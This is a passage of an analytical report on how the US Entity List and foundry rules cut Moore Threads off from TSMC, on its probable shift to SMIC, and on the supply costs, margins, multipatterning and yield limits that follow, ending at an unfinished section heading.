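# Moore Threads: chip manufacturing and supply chain after US sanctions

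## How Moore Threads' chips are made, and what the Entity List cut off

Moore Threads is a Beijing company that designs graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that run many calculations at once and so suit both computer graphics and artificial intelligence. Zhang Jianzhong, formerly general manager of Nvidia's China business, founded it in 2020. It sells graphics cards for desktop computers, accelerator cards for training and running AI models, and server clusters built from those cards. It owns no factory, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made its earlier chips. It lost access to TSMC in October 2023, when the United States put it on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of organisations that may receive controlled items only under licence.

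Much of the public information about Moore Threads comes from its *首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市招股说明书*, the prospectus for its November 2025 share offering in Shanghai, which raised about 8 billion yuan. The company took in 438 million yuan in 2024 and spent 1.36 billion yuan on research and development. In mid-2025, 873 of its 1,122 employees worked in research.

### From design file to finished card

Moore Threads is a fabless company, meaning it designs chips and pays other firms to manufacture, package and test them. It first specifies what the chip must do, how fast it must do it, and how many processing cores it will have. Engineers then describe the logic in a hardware description language, simulate it to find errors, and turn it into circuits and then into a physical layout. In the last stage, they depend on electronic design automation (EDA) software to check that the layout obeys the manufacturing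 rules and matches the intended circuit, and that timing and power consumption stay within limits.

A chip designer can license ready-made circuit blocks, known as IP (intellectual property), from other firms instead of designing every part itself. Moore Threads counts IP among its main purchases, along with foundry services, packaging, testing and electronic equipment.

The finished layout goes to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs. This handover is called the tape-out. The foundry matches the design to a process node, a generation of manufacturing technology with a label such as 7 nm. It then makes a set of photomasks, the stencils that carry the circuit pattern, and uses them to produce the first chips. If these work, volume production can follow; otherwise, the engineers look for the fault, revise the design and tape out again.

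The foundry uses light to print the pattern onto a wafer, a disc of silicon. It then etches the pattern, adds impurities that change how the silicon conducts, and deposits thin films, repeating the cycle to build up transistors and the metal wiring above them. The layout and masks are made for one foundry's process, so a designer that loses its foundry can't send the same file to another. It has to redo much of the physical design and pay for new masks.

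Packaging and testing firms then test the wafer before cutting it into individual chips, called dies. They mount each die in a protective package with electrical contacts, then test it again, both on its own and in a working system. Moore Threads says dies from the same design can differ by up to 100 MHz in clock speed, so the firms reject faulty dies and sort the rest into grades. The company's MTT S80 and MTT S70 cards use the same chip, but the S80 has 4,096 cores and the S70 has 3,548. This is probably because the S70 uses partly disabled dies, which chip companies commonly sell in cheaper cards, though Moore Threads does not give that as the reason.

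Finally, a contract manufacturer mounts the packaged chip, its memory and other components on a circuit board and tests the card for stability over long runs. Moore Threads supplies the layouts for the chip, package and board but makes none of them. It also buys servers and network equipment for clusters.

### The chips and the cards that use them

The dates below are the company's own, and mark the year in which a chip taped out successfully or went on sale.

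| Chip | Date | Main cards | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudi (first generation) | 2021 | MTT S10, S30, S50, S2000 | Office and professional graphics |
| Chunxiao (second) | 2022 | MTT S80, S70, S3000 | Games, cloud desktops |
| Quyuan (third) | 2023 | MTT S4000 | AI training and inference |
| Pinghu (fourth) | 2024 | MTT S5000 | Training of large AI models |
| Huashan (sixth) | In development in mid-2025; no launch date given | Not given | Training and running large AI models |
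| Lushan (graphics line) | In development in mid-2025; no launch date given | Not given | Mid-range and high-end graphics, with a target of two to three times the S80's performance |

Moore Threads' fifth-generation chip, Pinghu 1S, was also in development in mid-2025. The company has a separate chip, Changjiang, for laptops, robots and cars.

Moore Threads had announced mass production of Sudi and Chunxiao before the US added it to the Entity List. Quyuan dates from the year of the listing and Pinghu is the first chip dated after it, so Pinghu is the test of whether the company could still get an advanced design manufactured. The company also needs chips in large numbers, because one KUAE2 cluster, built on the S5000, holds 10,240 GPUs. A single large customer therefore needs as many working chips as a foundry might otherwise spread over a whole product line.

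### The October 2023 listing

The restrictions come from *Entity List Additions* (2023), a notice from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export-control agency, that took effect on 17 October 2023. It lists thirteen Chinese companies. Three are Moore Threads' own, in Beijing, Chengdu and Shanghai. Moore Threads also appears to hold stakes in two others, Light Cloud in Hangzhou and Superburning Semiconductor in Nanjing, based on the affiliates in its prospectus. Most of the rest belong to Biren, a rival GPU designer.

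The agency said it listed these companies because they develop advanced computing chips that can provide AI capabilities for weapons of mass destruction, advanced weapons systems and high-tech surveillance. Its case rests on how the chips could be used, and it did not accuse Moore Threads of selling to the Chinese military or of any other particular transaction. A company that still designs GPUs would find that case hard to rebut. Moore Threads replied that it had "strictly abided by the laws and regulations" of the relevant jurisdictions, according to The Korea Times' *US sanctions on Biren and Moore Threads strike strong blow*.

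Under the notice, anyone supplying the listed companies needs a licence for every item subject to US export regulations, and the agency reviews applications under a presumption of denial. The only grace period, which ran to 16 November 2023, covered shipments already on a carrier on the day the rule took effect, but not wafers still in production. The interagency committee in charge of the list can add a company by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one.

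### Why a Taiwanese foundry needs an American licence

A chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan and ships to Beijing never touches American soil. US law reaches it through the foreign direct product rule, which extends licensing to goods made abroad with American technology or equipment. The steps are these:

1. A foreign-made chip falls under US export regulations if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software. It also does so if it comes from a plant, or a major component of a plant, that is itself such a product.
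2. Advanced foundries meet that test. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), the agency wrote that production of advanced-node chips "requires U.S. technology, software, and tools".
3. Moore Threads' entry on the list carries a "footnote 4" designation. This ties the direct product rule to the company itself, so that foreign-made chips count as controlled items whenever it is a party to the deal.
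4. The foundry therefore needs a US licence before it can ship, and the agency starts from refusal.

Hughes Hubbard's *U.S. Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security Rule* interprets the designation the same way and adds that it also covers parties acting on a listed company's behalf. Using an ordinary trading company as an intermediary therefore does not avoid the restrictions.

The listing is broader than the performance limits Washington had set a year earlier, in October 2022, which covered chips above a certain computing power. TSMC suspended work for Biren in 2022, before Biren was listed, to comply with US rules, according to a Bloomberg report cited by The Korea Times. A designer in that position could in principle return with a weaker chip. A listed company can't avoid the licence requirement that way, because it applies to the customer, whether the chip is for basic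 office graphics or AI. Huawei's chip unit, HiSilicon, had already lost access to TSMC through such a requirement after Huawei was listed in 2019.

The restriction applies to foundries "wherever located", according to Arnold & Porter's *Higher Fences and an Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023), and the licence requirement covers transfers within a country. On its face, then, a Chinese foundry that uses American equipment also needs a licence to deliver chips to Moore Threads. In practice, the rule is probably harder to enforce against a Chinese foundry, because Washington has less leverage over it than over TSMC, which could lose American customers and suppliers.

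### What the January 2025 foundry rule added

Even after the listing, a foundry that refused Moore Threads by name could still take an order from an unfamiliar design firm acting as a front, or from a customer who understated a chip's performance. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in January 2025 that it had seen persistent evasion through intermediaries and shell companies. Its existing warning sign for foundries was a chip with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory (HBM, stacked memory beside the processor). This was too loose, because smaller chips could exceed the performance limit. A customer could also order a die just under the threshold and have another firm package it into something more powerful.

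The agency therefore based its new rule on things that a foundry can check for itself. Foundries and packaging firms must now presume that an advanced logic chip belongs to the controlled class of data-centre AI chips. The rule reaches back to the 16/14 nm generation, according to Caixin Global's *How Chinese Chipmakers Could React to Tighter U.S. Export Controls* (2025), and TSMC began seeking exemptions for affected customers. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* explains that some chips escape the controls if their makers neither design nor market them for data centres, but the foundry must now presume that they are designed or marketed for that use.

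A supplier can overcome the presumption in three ways:

- **The designer is trusted.** The agency named 33 approved designers at the start, among them Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Taiwan's MediaTek. Other firms from Taiwan and from a set of mostly allied countries could count as "authorised" if they agreed to reporting. Since 13 April 2026 that status lasts only 180 days from an application for full approval.
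- **The foundry packages the chip itself**, outside China and other restricted destinations, and attests to its size. The basic test, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini sets it out, is a finished package with fewer than 30 billion transistors. Chips without HBM get more room. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, from a Washington think tank, puts the range at about 30 to 40 billion, depending on HBM and the year of export.
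- **An approved packaging firm attests to the transistor count.** The first list had 24 names, including TSMC, Samsung, Amkor and ASE.

Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China cannot join either list. The rule changed little in law for Moore Threads itself, since its orders already needed a licence that the agency expected to refuse. It mainly affected orders placed through front companies, which now have to get past the presumption, the count and the vetting form to use an advanced foundry.

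### Whether the rules still stand

Washington has since loosened some chip controls but has not loosened these. Willkie's *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China* (2026) notes that it rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, a companion measure from the same week in January 2025. That rule had imposed a worldwide licence requirement on advanced AI chips. The requirement for China dates from October 2022 and did not depend on that rule.

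In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security moved a narrow group of chips bound for China from presumed denial to case-by-case review. The group includes Nvidia's H200, its equivalents and less advanced chips, provided they are already on sale in the United States and pass independent testing there (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). EMSNow's *A Mixed Bag of Chips*, a trade-press account, reports that the change covers exports from the United States but not re-exports or transfers within a country. It therefore does not help Moore Threads get chips made in Taiwan. If anything, the company is worse off, because its Chinese customers may now be able to buy a strong Nvidia chip while Moore Threads still cannot use Nvidia's foundry.

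Both the listing and the foundry rule appear to be in force in late 2026, an inference based on the lack of any known repeal rather than on a recent statement by the agency.

### Materials, licensed blocks and design software

In its prospectus, Moore Threads wrote mildly that its Entity List designation places "certain limits" on buying US-made materials and on buying or using intellectual property and development tools that contain American technology. The company has responded with domestic substitutes and in-house development. It warned that new suppliers may cost more and that, in an extreme case, further restrictions could cut revenue sharply. It did not mention the most important loss, foundry access, in this passage, although its list of limits is open-ended.

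Moore Threads' prepayments to suppliers rose from 76 million yuan at the end of 2023 to 567 million a year later and 1.13 billion in mid-2025, more than its revenue for the preceding six months. The company attributed the rise to growing orders and to changed conditions that require it to order early and pay part of the price in advance. It did not say how much of the rise comes from sanctions.

Moore Threads has reduced its dependence on licensed circuit blocks by designing some of its own. One of its research projects under way in 2025 covered in-house blocks including a processor core, a memory controller, on-chip networking and a chip-to-chip link. The company still buys IP from outside as well.

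Design software is the least documented of the inputs. The leading EDA suppliers, Synopsys and Cadence, are American, and The Korea Times reported in 2023 that the listing could bar the company from US design tools. Copies bought before the listing may not work indefinitely, since such tools often need software keys to keep running, and the Bureau of Industry and Security clarified its controls on certain keys in December 2024. Moore Threads has described which checks it runs with EDA software, but not whose software it uses. It evidently has working tools, since it had several new chips in development in mid-2025. It is not established whether the tools are older American licences, Chinese replacements or a mixture, and the answer could differ between a chip at a mature node and one at the most advanced node a Chinese foundry can offer.

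## The move from TSMC to domestic manufacturing

Moore Threads has not named the foundry that makes its current chips, so the evidence comes from teardowns, launch dates and purchasing records. That evidence is strongest for the Chunxiao GPU. TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart, removed the die from an MTT S80 card, stripped it down to the transistor gates and measured the small logic cells that fill most of its area. Its report, *Moore Threads Chunxiao GPU TSMC N7 FinFET HKMG CMOS Process*, identifies the process as N7, TSMC's 7 nm generation. Cell dimensions vary between foundries, so these measurements are much stronger evidence than a company's description of its own products.

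| Chip | Likely foundry | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sudi | TSMC, probably at 12 nm | Inferred from the company's account of its progress from 12 nm to 7 nm |
| Chunxiao | TSMC, at 7 nm | Documented by teardown |
| Quyuan | Probably TSMC for the first chips; unknown after October 2023 | Inferred from the launch date and supplier records |
| Pinghu | Unknown, possibly SMIC | Inferred by elimination |

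In its draft prospectus, which the Chinese broker Huaan Securities summarised in July 2025, Moore Threads described a quick move from 12 nm to volume production at 7 nm and more advanced nodes. Chunxiao is a 7 nm chip, so the 12 nm chip is presumably its predecessor, Sudi.

Moore Threads launched Quyuan in September 2023, a few weeks before the Entity List designation. A foundry needs months to turn a finished layout into working chips, so the first Quyuan chips probably came from a foundry that still accepted the company's orders. The supplier records in the final prospectus fit this, although Moore Threads replaced most suppliers' names with letters. Its largest supplier in both years was "Supplier L", which sold it wafers and tape-out services for 289 million yuan in 2022 and 131 million in 2023. Supplier L was not among the top five suppliers in 2024 or the first half of 2025. Given what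 the teardown found, Supplier L is probably TSMC or an agent for TSMC.

### Whether SMIC makes the newer chips

Commentators often name SMIC, China's largest foundry, as the maker of Pinghu. They infer this mostly by elimination, because TSMC can no longer supply Moore Threads and SMIC is the best-known Chinese manufacturer near the 7 nm level. This is plausible, but the draft prospectus contains less evidence for it than one might expect.

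In that draft, Moore Threads separated "international" processes from domestic ones and listed its volume production, from 12 nm to 7 nm and beyond, as international. Under domestic processes, it described joint work with an unnamed Chinese foundry on a design kit for FinFET transistors (the fin-shaped kind that foundries use at advanced nodes), and trial tape-outs of key parts of a GPU. These steps come before production, and if a Chinese foundry had already been producing Pinghu in quantity by mid-2025, Moore Threads would probably have reported it.

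There are two reasons not to rely too heavily on this passage. The Chinese phrase for "international advanced" processes can also mean world-standard processes, wherever the factory is, although the contrast with domestic processes suggests it means foreign ones here. Moore Threads also had good reason to say little about any Chinese foundry it used, since publicity could draw American attention to a supplier that depends on American equipment.

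In the draft's fundraising plans, Moore Threads proposed to spend 2.5 billion yuan on a new AI chip, 2.5 billion on a graphics chip and 1.98 billion on a successor to its Changjiang chip. It promised an advanced *domestic* process only for the Changjiang successor. For the two larger projects, it wrote only "advanced process". It may have been less sure of domestic production for those two chips, or more guarded about it.

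Moore Threads' later sales make it unlikely that the company is relying on old inventory. Its audited accounts show inventory of 512 million yuan in mid-2025. Over the next twelve months, it sold goods that cost it about 1.05 billion yuan, a figure calculated from its 2025 results and the half-year results in Global Times' *China's 'Nvidia alternative' Moore Threads posts 147.42% growth in H1 revenue* (2026). Some of that cost was for servers, memory and other parts, but the company very likely also received a large number of newly made GPUs during the year. A Chinese foundry is the most plausible source. SMIC is the leading candidate, but the filings do not confirm this.

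### What changing foundry involves

A GPU's logic can stay the same when the chip moves to a new foundry, but engineers have to redo most of the physical design. Each foundry gives its customers a process design kit, a set of files that describes how its transistors behave and which shapes it can print, including how narrow a wire can be and how close together two wires can run. A layout that follows TSMC's rules will break another foundry's rules in many places, even when both call the process 7 nm.

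The work then runs roughly as follows:

1. **Logic cells.** Engineers translate the design into the new foundry's library of ready-drawn logic gates. These differ in size, speed and power use, so the same design may come out larger or slower.
2. **On-chip memory.** Memory cells depend closely on the process. Moore Threads designed its own, which it says are 10% denser, and would have to redraw and retest them.
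3. **Interfaces and clocks.** Circuits that send signals off the chip or generate its clock are partly analogue, and their behaviour depends on the exact electrical properties of the transistors. Engineers can't simply resize them. If the old version came from an outside supplier, that supplier may have no version for the new process, or may need an American licence to sell one.
4. **Physical layout.** Software places and connects the cells again, and the engineers repeat their checks.
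5. **Masks and tape-out.** The company pays for a new mask set and tapes out again.
6. **Testing and production.** Engineers write new test limits and repeat the reliability tests, while the foundry works to raise the yield, the share of dies that work.

Foundry customers normally receive a finished design kit, but Moore Threads was helping to develop one. This suggests that the process was still immature, at least for large GPUs. Designers in that position may have to revise a layout each time the foundry changes its rules.

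The company also needs design software that supports the new process. In the first half of 2025, more than a year after the US added it to the Entity List, it was still able to buy 29 million yuan of such software from "Supplier JA", its fourth-largest supplier in that period. The prospectus does not identify JA, but JA is more likely to be Chinese than American, because an American vendor would have needed a licence.

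Pinghu launched about a year after Quyuan, the same interval as between the earlier generations, so the launch dates show no obvious delay. However, a successful tape-out can come long before a steady supply of chips. Moore Threads still had a Quyuan development project open in mid-2025, nearly two years after the launch. Either a redesign for another foundry or continued software work, which the project also covered, would explain that.

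Moore Threads' spending on tape-outs and outside technical services rose from 115 million yuan in 2023 to 386 million in 2024. A new generation of chips would have required some of that spending at any foundry, so the increase is better treated as an upper limit on what the move added to these costs than as an estimate. Total research spending rose only slightly, from 1.33 billion yuan to 1.36 billion. That total would include staff time on the redesign, which the company does not report separately.

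Moore Threads also disclosed two direct losses from being placed on the US Entity List. It wrote off all of the roughly 45 million yuan it had prepaid to overseas semiconductor suppliers that could no longer deliver, and another 3.9 million yuan of production equipment stranded at suppliers that had stopped working with it. Both sums are small compared with its 2023 loss of 1.7 billion yuan.

### What Moore Threads buys, and from whom

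The purchasing records show a sharp change in 2024. Amounts are in millions of yuan.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | First half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Materials (wafers, servers, electronic parts) | 295 | 182 | 521 | 81 |
| Tape-outs and technical services | 131 | 115 | 386 | 70 |
| Outsourced processing, mainly packaging and testing | 73 | 22 | 54 | 6 |
| Top five suppliers' share of purchases | 58% | 48% | 63% | 53% |
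| Related parties' share of purchases | 1.2% | 6.6% | 36.4% | 27.5% |
| Prepayments at end of period | 48 | 76 | 567 | 1,135 |
| Stock at end of period | 251 | 275 | 647 | 512 |

After Supplier L drops out, none of the top five suppliers is listed as selling wafers. The largest supplier in 2024 was "Supplier S1", which together with companies under the same control sold Moore Threads 377 million yuan of "raw materials, assets and services". S1 and an affiliate, S2, are related parties because a close family member of founder Zhang Jianzhong's wife controls both. Supplier Y, which sells technical services, belongs to a close family member of Ma Fengxiang, the head of chip development.

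The filing does not specify what S1 sold, but at least 149 million yuan of its 2024 sales to Moore Threads must have been services. Moore Threads bought about 612 million yuan of materials and assets that year, and three other large suppliers, which sold servers, network equipment, memory and circuit boards, accounted for 384 million of that. This leaves at most 228 million yuan of materials and assets that S1 could have supplied. S1 may have arranged some tape-outs, which are one of the main services Moore Threads buys. But it had sold servers and network equipment the year before, so it could equally have sold some other technical service.

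S2 matters more for the supply of chips. In mid-2025, Moore Threads' outstanding prepayments to S2 were 803 million yuan, 71% of its total prepayments and about eighteen times the 44 million yuan of assets and materials S2 had delivered in the preceding six months. S2 is very unlikely to be a foundry, since an advanced one costs billions of dollars to build. It is more likely a trading company or other intermediary, in which case the largest payment in the supply chain does not go directly to whoever makes the goods.

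Those goods could be wafers, since a foundry that doesn't want to be named in a public prospectus might prefer to sell through a third party, and a chip designer competing for scarce capacity might have to pay well ahead. They could also be memory or servers, which Moore Threads needs in bulk for its clusters. The company's reasons for paying more in advance, including strategic stockpiling from 2023, fit any of these goods. The prepayments are good evidence that supply had become harder to secure, but much weaker evidence of who the suppliers were.

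CITIC Securities, which sponsored Moore Threads' share offering, warned that suppliers might demand a larger share of payment in advance or take longer to deliver. If a supplier failed, Moore Threads might have to write off the money it had advanced, as it did in 2023. In mid-2025, most of the advances were recent, but 78 million yuan had been outstanding for more than a year.

Packaging and testing fees roughly track how many chips the company finishes. They fell by 70% in 2023, but the US sanctions listing affected only the last eleven weeks of that year. Weak demand is a better explanation, since Moore Threads had sold only 32 server cards for every 100 it made in 2022. The fall to 6 million yuan in the first half of 2025 is harder to explain by weak demand, because revenue was growing fast. In those six months the company sold 140 server cards for every 100 it made, running down its stock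 while it waited for goods it had already paid for.

### The remaining Chunxiao stock

Moore Threads apparently had no plan to move Chunxiao, its 2022 graphics chip, to another foundry after losing the original one. In its forecast for 2025 to 2027, the company assumed that it would only sell off its existing stock of desktop graphics products, at book value. Moving Chunxiao would have required a redesign and new masks, which few companies would pay for when the chip's main card, the S80, retails for around a thousand yuan. Desktop products brought in only about 2.5% of revenue in 2024, so the company can afford to let the line run out until its next graphics chip, Lushan, is ready.

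According to CITIC's letter, Moore Threads had written down its Chunxiao inventory by 6.5% as of mid-2025, compared with 12.2% for its inventory as a whole. This suggests that the company still expected to sell the chips, and that other inventory, perhaps including the older Sudi chips, had lost more of its value.

### Revenue and margins since the change

Moore Threads has kept growing despite supply problems. The company reported revenue of 1.505 billion yuan for 2025, more than three times the 2024 figure, and exceeded that total in the first half of 2026. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of the goods sold, has fallen. The margins below are calculated from reported revenue and either costs or gross profit.

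| Period | Revenue (million yuan) | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 124 | 26% |
| 2024 | 438 | 71% |
| First half of 2025 | 702 | 69% |
| Second half of 2025 | 803 | 62% |
| First half of 2026 | 1,736 | 57% |

The product mix is one possible cause of the fall in margin. A cluster includes servers and network equipment that Moore Threads buys from others, and it probably earns a lower margin on those than on its own chips. But clusters were already the main business when margins were high. They made up 42% of revenue in 2024, and a single cluster customer accounted for 57% in the first half of 2025, yet the margin fell by less than two percentage points between those periods. The mix could still have contributed in 2026, when the company won a cluster order worth 660 million yuan in the first quarter.

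Higher supply costs fit the timing better. In early 2025 the company was selling partly from inventory bought at earlier prices. As that ran down, it had to sell more goods made under its new supply arrangements. If selling prices had stayed the same, unit costs would have had to rise by about 39% for gross margin to fall from 69% to 57%. Lower yields at a new foundry or more expensive memory could each cause an increase of that size.

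Supply costs explain the decline better than product mix does, but price cuts explain it at least as well as supply costs. In its prospectus, Moore Threads forecast that prices for its AI products would fall by about 35% between 2025 and 2027 while the cost of each product stayed stable. With constant costs, a 28% price cut would account for the whole decline, so the company may have been charging less, as it had planned.

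Moore Threads expected its first profit, excluding one-off items, in 2027, and calculated that a gross margin just 2% below plan would delay it to 2028. According to Global Times, its net loss for the first half of 2026 fell almost 96% from a year earlier, so it is losing less than it once expected.

Moore Threads (2026) reported that its operations used 1.49 billion yuan in cash in the first quarter of 2026, about twice the quarter's revenue and twice the outflow a year earlier. Research spending of 369 million yuan made up only about a quarter of that. Further advance payments to suppliers would account for much of the rest, although slow-paying customers could also have contributed, since customers' unpaid bills had already grown from 78 million yuan to 383 million in the first half of 2025.

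## What SMIC's processes and capacity allow

If a Chinese foundry makes Moore Threads' current chips, SMIC's technology very likely limits them, because SMIC is the only Chinese foundry with an established 7 nm business. TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm, lists Moore Threads as a user of SMIC's N+2 process, but Moore Threads has not confirmed this. SMIC can make large GPUs, but it loses more of them to defects than TSMC would, and many other Chinese designers also want its wafers.

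### Printing 7 nm features without EUV

SMIC prints its circuits with deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which use light with a wavelength of 193 nm. The best of them, immersion machines, hold a film of water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. One exposure can print lines as close as about 80 nm apart, measured center to center, but the finest wires in a 7 nm-class chip are 40 nm apart or less. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nm light and can print such lines in one exposure. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of EUV machines and has never shipped one to China.

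SMIC therefore builds fine patterns out of coarser ones. It can split a pattern between several masks and print them in turn, with each pass filling gaps left by the one before. For the finest layers, it uses a method called self-aligned patterning:

1. The DUV machine prints lines at a spacing it can manage.
2. The foundry coats the lines with a thin film, then etches it so that film remains only on the two sides of each line.
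3. It removes the original lines, leaving twice as many strips of film, at half the spacing.
4. It can repeat the process on those strips to get four times the original number.
5. Further masks cut the strips wherever the circuit needs a gap.

*Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026), a teardown for the research firm SemiAnalysis, found signs of fourfold patterning in a Huawei phone chip made on SMIC's newest process. The fins in the chip's transistors are about 32 nm apart, which fits a printed spacing of 128 nm divided by four. The wires in its lowest wiring layer are 32.5 nm apart and also appear to need fourfold patterning. In TSMC's comparable N6 process, the lowest wires are about 40 nm apart, so twofold patterning is enough.

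Each extra round adds film, etching and cleaning steps, any of which can leave a defect. Additional masks cost money and must line up with the earlier patterns to within a few nanometres. The extra steps also keep the wafer in the factory longer. JP Morgan analysts, cited by 3DTested, estimated that SMIC takes about six months to make the chips for Huawei's Ascend 910C AI processor, and that packaging and assembly take two more. If Moore Threads faced a similar lead time, it would have to order chips about eight months before it could sell the cards, which may be one reason its prepayments are so large.

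### SMIC's nodes compared with TSMC's

SMIC's N+2 process appeared in Huawei phones in 2023, and N+3 followed in late 2025. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified N+3 in Huawei's Kirin 9030 and described the process as a scaled version of SMIC's 7 nm-class technology. According to heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology*, TechInsights found that N+3 "still scales significantly worse" than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung, although people often call it a 5 nm process.

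In the table below, the N+3, N6 and N+4 figures come from Ahmad and Wagner. The figure for N3P, which TSMC will use for Nvidia's Rubin GPU, comes from the research group Epoch AI. The N+2 figure is calculated from the size of its logic cells.

| Process | Million transistors per mm² | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SMIC N+2 | About 93 | In volume production |
| TSMC N6 | 108 | Mature |
| SMIC N+3 | 113 | In volume production |
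| SMIC N+4 | 138 (estimate) | Future process |
| TSMC N3P | 224 | In volume production |

SMIC's best process in volume production has about half the density of TSMC's N3P, and TSMC now also sells a 2 nm generation. A GPU designer at SMIC must therefore use fewer cores or more silicon. Higher power consumption is another handicap. Ahmad and Wagner compared the fastest core in the Kirin 9030 with one of Apple's low-power cores. The Apple core did 20% more work on integer tasks and drew 1 watt, compared with 4.5 watts for the Kirin core. Part of that gap comes from Huawei's design, so the comparison overstates the difference between the foundries.

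Ahmad and Wagner think SMIC could reach the density of TSMC's 5 nm process with N+4, but more layers would need fourfold patterning. They expect the move from N+3 to N+4 to take longer and cost more than the move from N+2 to N+3. Epoch AI expects Huawei's first N+4 AI chip in late 2028.

### Why defects matter most for large GPUs

Defects fall more or less at random across a wafer, so a larger die is more likely to contain one. A common approximation is:

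yield = exp(−A × D)

Here A is the die's area in square centimetres and D is the number of defects per square centimetre. The figures below are illustrative, not Moore Threads' own. They assume a standard 300 mm wafer, and the last column uses the 10,240 GPUs in a KUAE2 cluster.

| Design | D | Yield per die | Working GPUs per wafer | Wafers per cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One 600 mm² die | 0.1 | 55% | 49 of 90 | 209 |
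| One 600 mm² die | 0.3 | 17% | 15 of 90 | 683 |
| Two 300 mm² dies | 0.3 | 41% | 40 of 98 pairs | 256 |

Tripling the defect density cuts the output of large GPUs by more than two-thirds. Foundries usually charge by the wafer, so the designer pays for the defective chips too.

Splitting the GPU into two smaller dies recovers most of the loss only if the manufacturer tests the dies before joining them. If it joined untested dies, both dies would work in only about 16 of the 98 pairs, hardly better than the single large die. Some packages will also fail during joining, and the links between the dies take up area.

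Huawei seems to have chosen smaller dies. Its 910C used two dies of about 665 mm² each, while the later Ascend 950 uses two of about 400 mm². Epoch AI thinks yield was the likely reason, because many of the older dies reportedly came from TSMC and the new chip depends much more on SMIC. At a defect density of 0.3 per cm², the smaller die would yield 30% instead of 14%.

The formula underestimates how many GPU dies can be sold because it counts any die with a defect as lost. A designer can often switch off the faulty cores and sell the chip in a cheaper card, as Moore Threads apparently did with the S70.

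Published yield figures for SMIC are hard to use because they rarely come with a die size. TrendForce puts yields on N+3 and N+4 at around 20%, and considers N+2 the most cost-effective choice for volume production. A 20% yield on a 400 mm² die implies about 0.4 defects per square centimetre, which is poor but workable. The same yield on a 140 mm² phone chip implies nearly 1.2 defects per square centimetre, which would make large GPUs close to impossible to produce. The N+4 figure is also doubtful because Ahmad and Wagner treat that process as still theoretical.

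If Moore Threads does use N+2, moving to N+3 could be worthwhile even at a somewhat higher defect density. Logic cells on N+3 are about 18% smaller, so a 600 mm² design might shrink to about 490 mm², and more dies would fit on each wafer. If N+2 has 0.3 defects per cm², N+3 would give more working chips per wafer as long as it had fewer than about 0.41. The defect density would have to be lower still to offset a more expensive wafer and the cost of the redesign.

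### Controls on machines, parts and servicing

SMIC's defect rate and capacity both depend on foreign equipment. Three governments control most of the supply, and TrendForce describes their rules as separate national systems:

- **The United States** restricts equipment for making advanced logic and memory chips, with stricter licensing for particular Chinese companies and factories.
- **The Netherlands** bans exports of EUV machines to China and requires licences for the more advanced immersion DUV machines.
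- **Japan** has controlled 23 categories of equipment since July 2023, including machines for lithography, etching, deposition, cleaning and inspection.

Differences between national export controls have helped SMIC. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), also from SemiAnalysis, says that Dutch and Japanese controls often follow American ones six months later or not at all. Chinese buyers use the interval to order years' worth of machines. ASML's older NXT:1980 immersion machine can make 7 nm-class chips, and in September 2025 ASML could still ship it to some SMIC sites. Companies in countries without such controls can also keep supplying spare parts, such as vacuum components from Switzerland's VAT Group.

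Servicing chipmaking machines may now matter more than selling new ones. The Netherlands and Japan let their companies maintain machines in Chinese factories, even models they could no longer sell there, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), a Dutch news report, says yields would start to deteriorate within 12 to 18 months without ASML's maintenance, but gives no basis for the estimate.

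A higher defect rate would cut output of large GPUs more than output of small chips. If defects rose from 0.3 to 0.4 per square centimetre, output of a 600 mm² die would fall by 45%, compared with 13% for a 140 mm² phone chip.

The MATCH Act, introduced in the Senate in April 2026, is meant to close these gaps. According to Senate Democrats and the Office of Senator Ricketts (2026), its main provisions would ban selling immersion DUV machines anywhere in China and tightly limit exports, servicing and technical support to every factory run by SMIC, Hua Hong, Huawei and two memory makers. Allied governments would have 150 days to match the American rules before Washington enforced them through the foreign direct product rule.

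The Dutch government rejected the bill in November 2026 and called its reach beyond US territory "unacceptable". ASML earned a third of its 2025 revenue in China, and its finance chief warned that a full servicing ban could cut total revenue by 14–15%.

In early December 2026 the bill was close to passing. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, and that the Senate Banking Committee's chairman gave the last approval needed on 3 December. Negotiators had replaced the servicing ban with a requirement for American permission, so the effect on SMIC would depend on how often Washington granted it.

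Domestic suppliers such as Naura and AMEC already sell etching and deposition machines to Chinese factories, but Chinese lithography machines are much further behind. In *Washington's Overlooked Leverage Over China's Chip Ambitions*, Chiu (2026) wrote in late October that Chinese chipmakers might receive a home-built immersion machine before the end of the year, but that such machines were not ready for production. For now, China relies on 343 DUV machines for advanced chipmaking. Chiu also argues that foreign servicing speeds up development of the Chinese machines. Epoch AI does not expect China to produce more advanced lithography machines of its own until after 2030.

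### How many wafers SMIC can make

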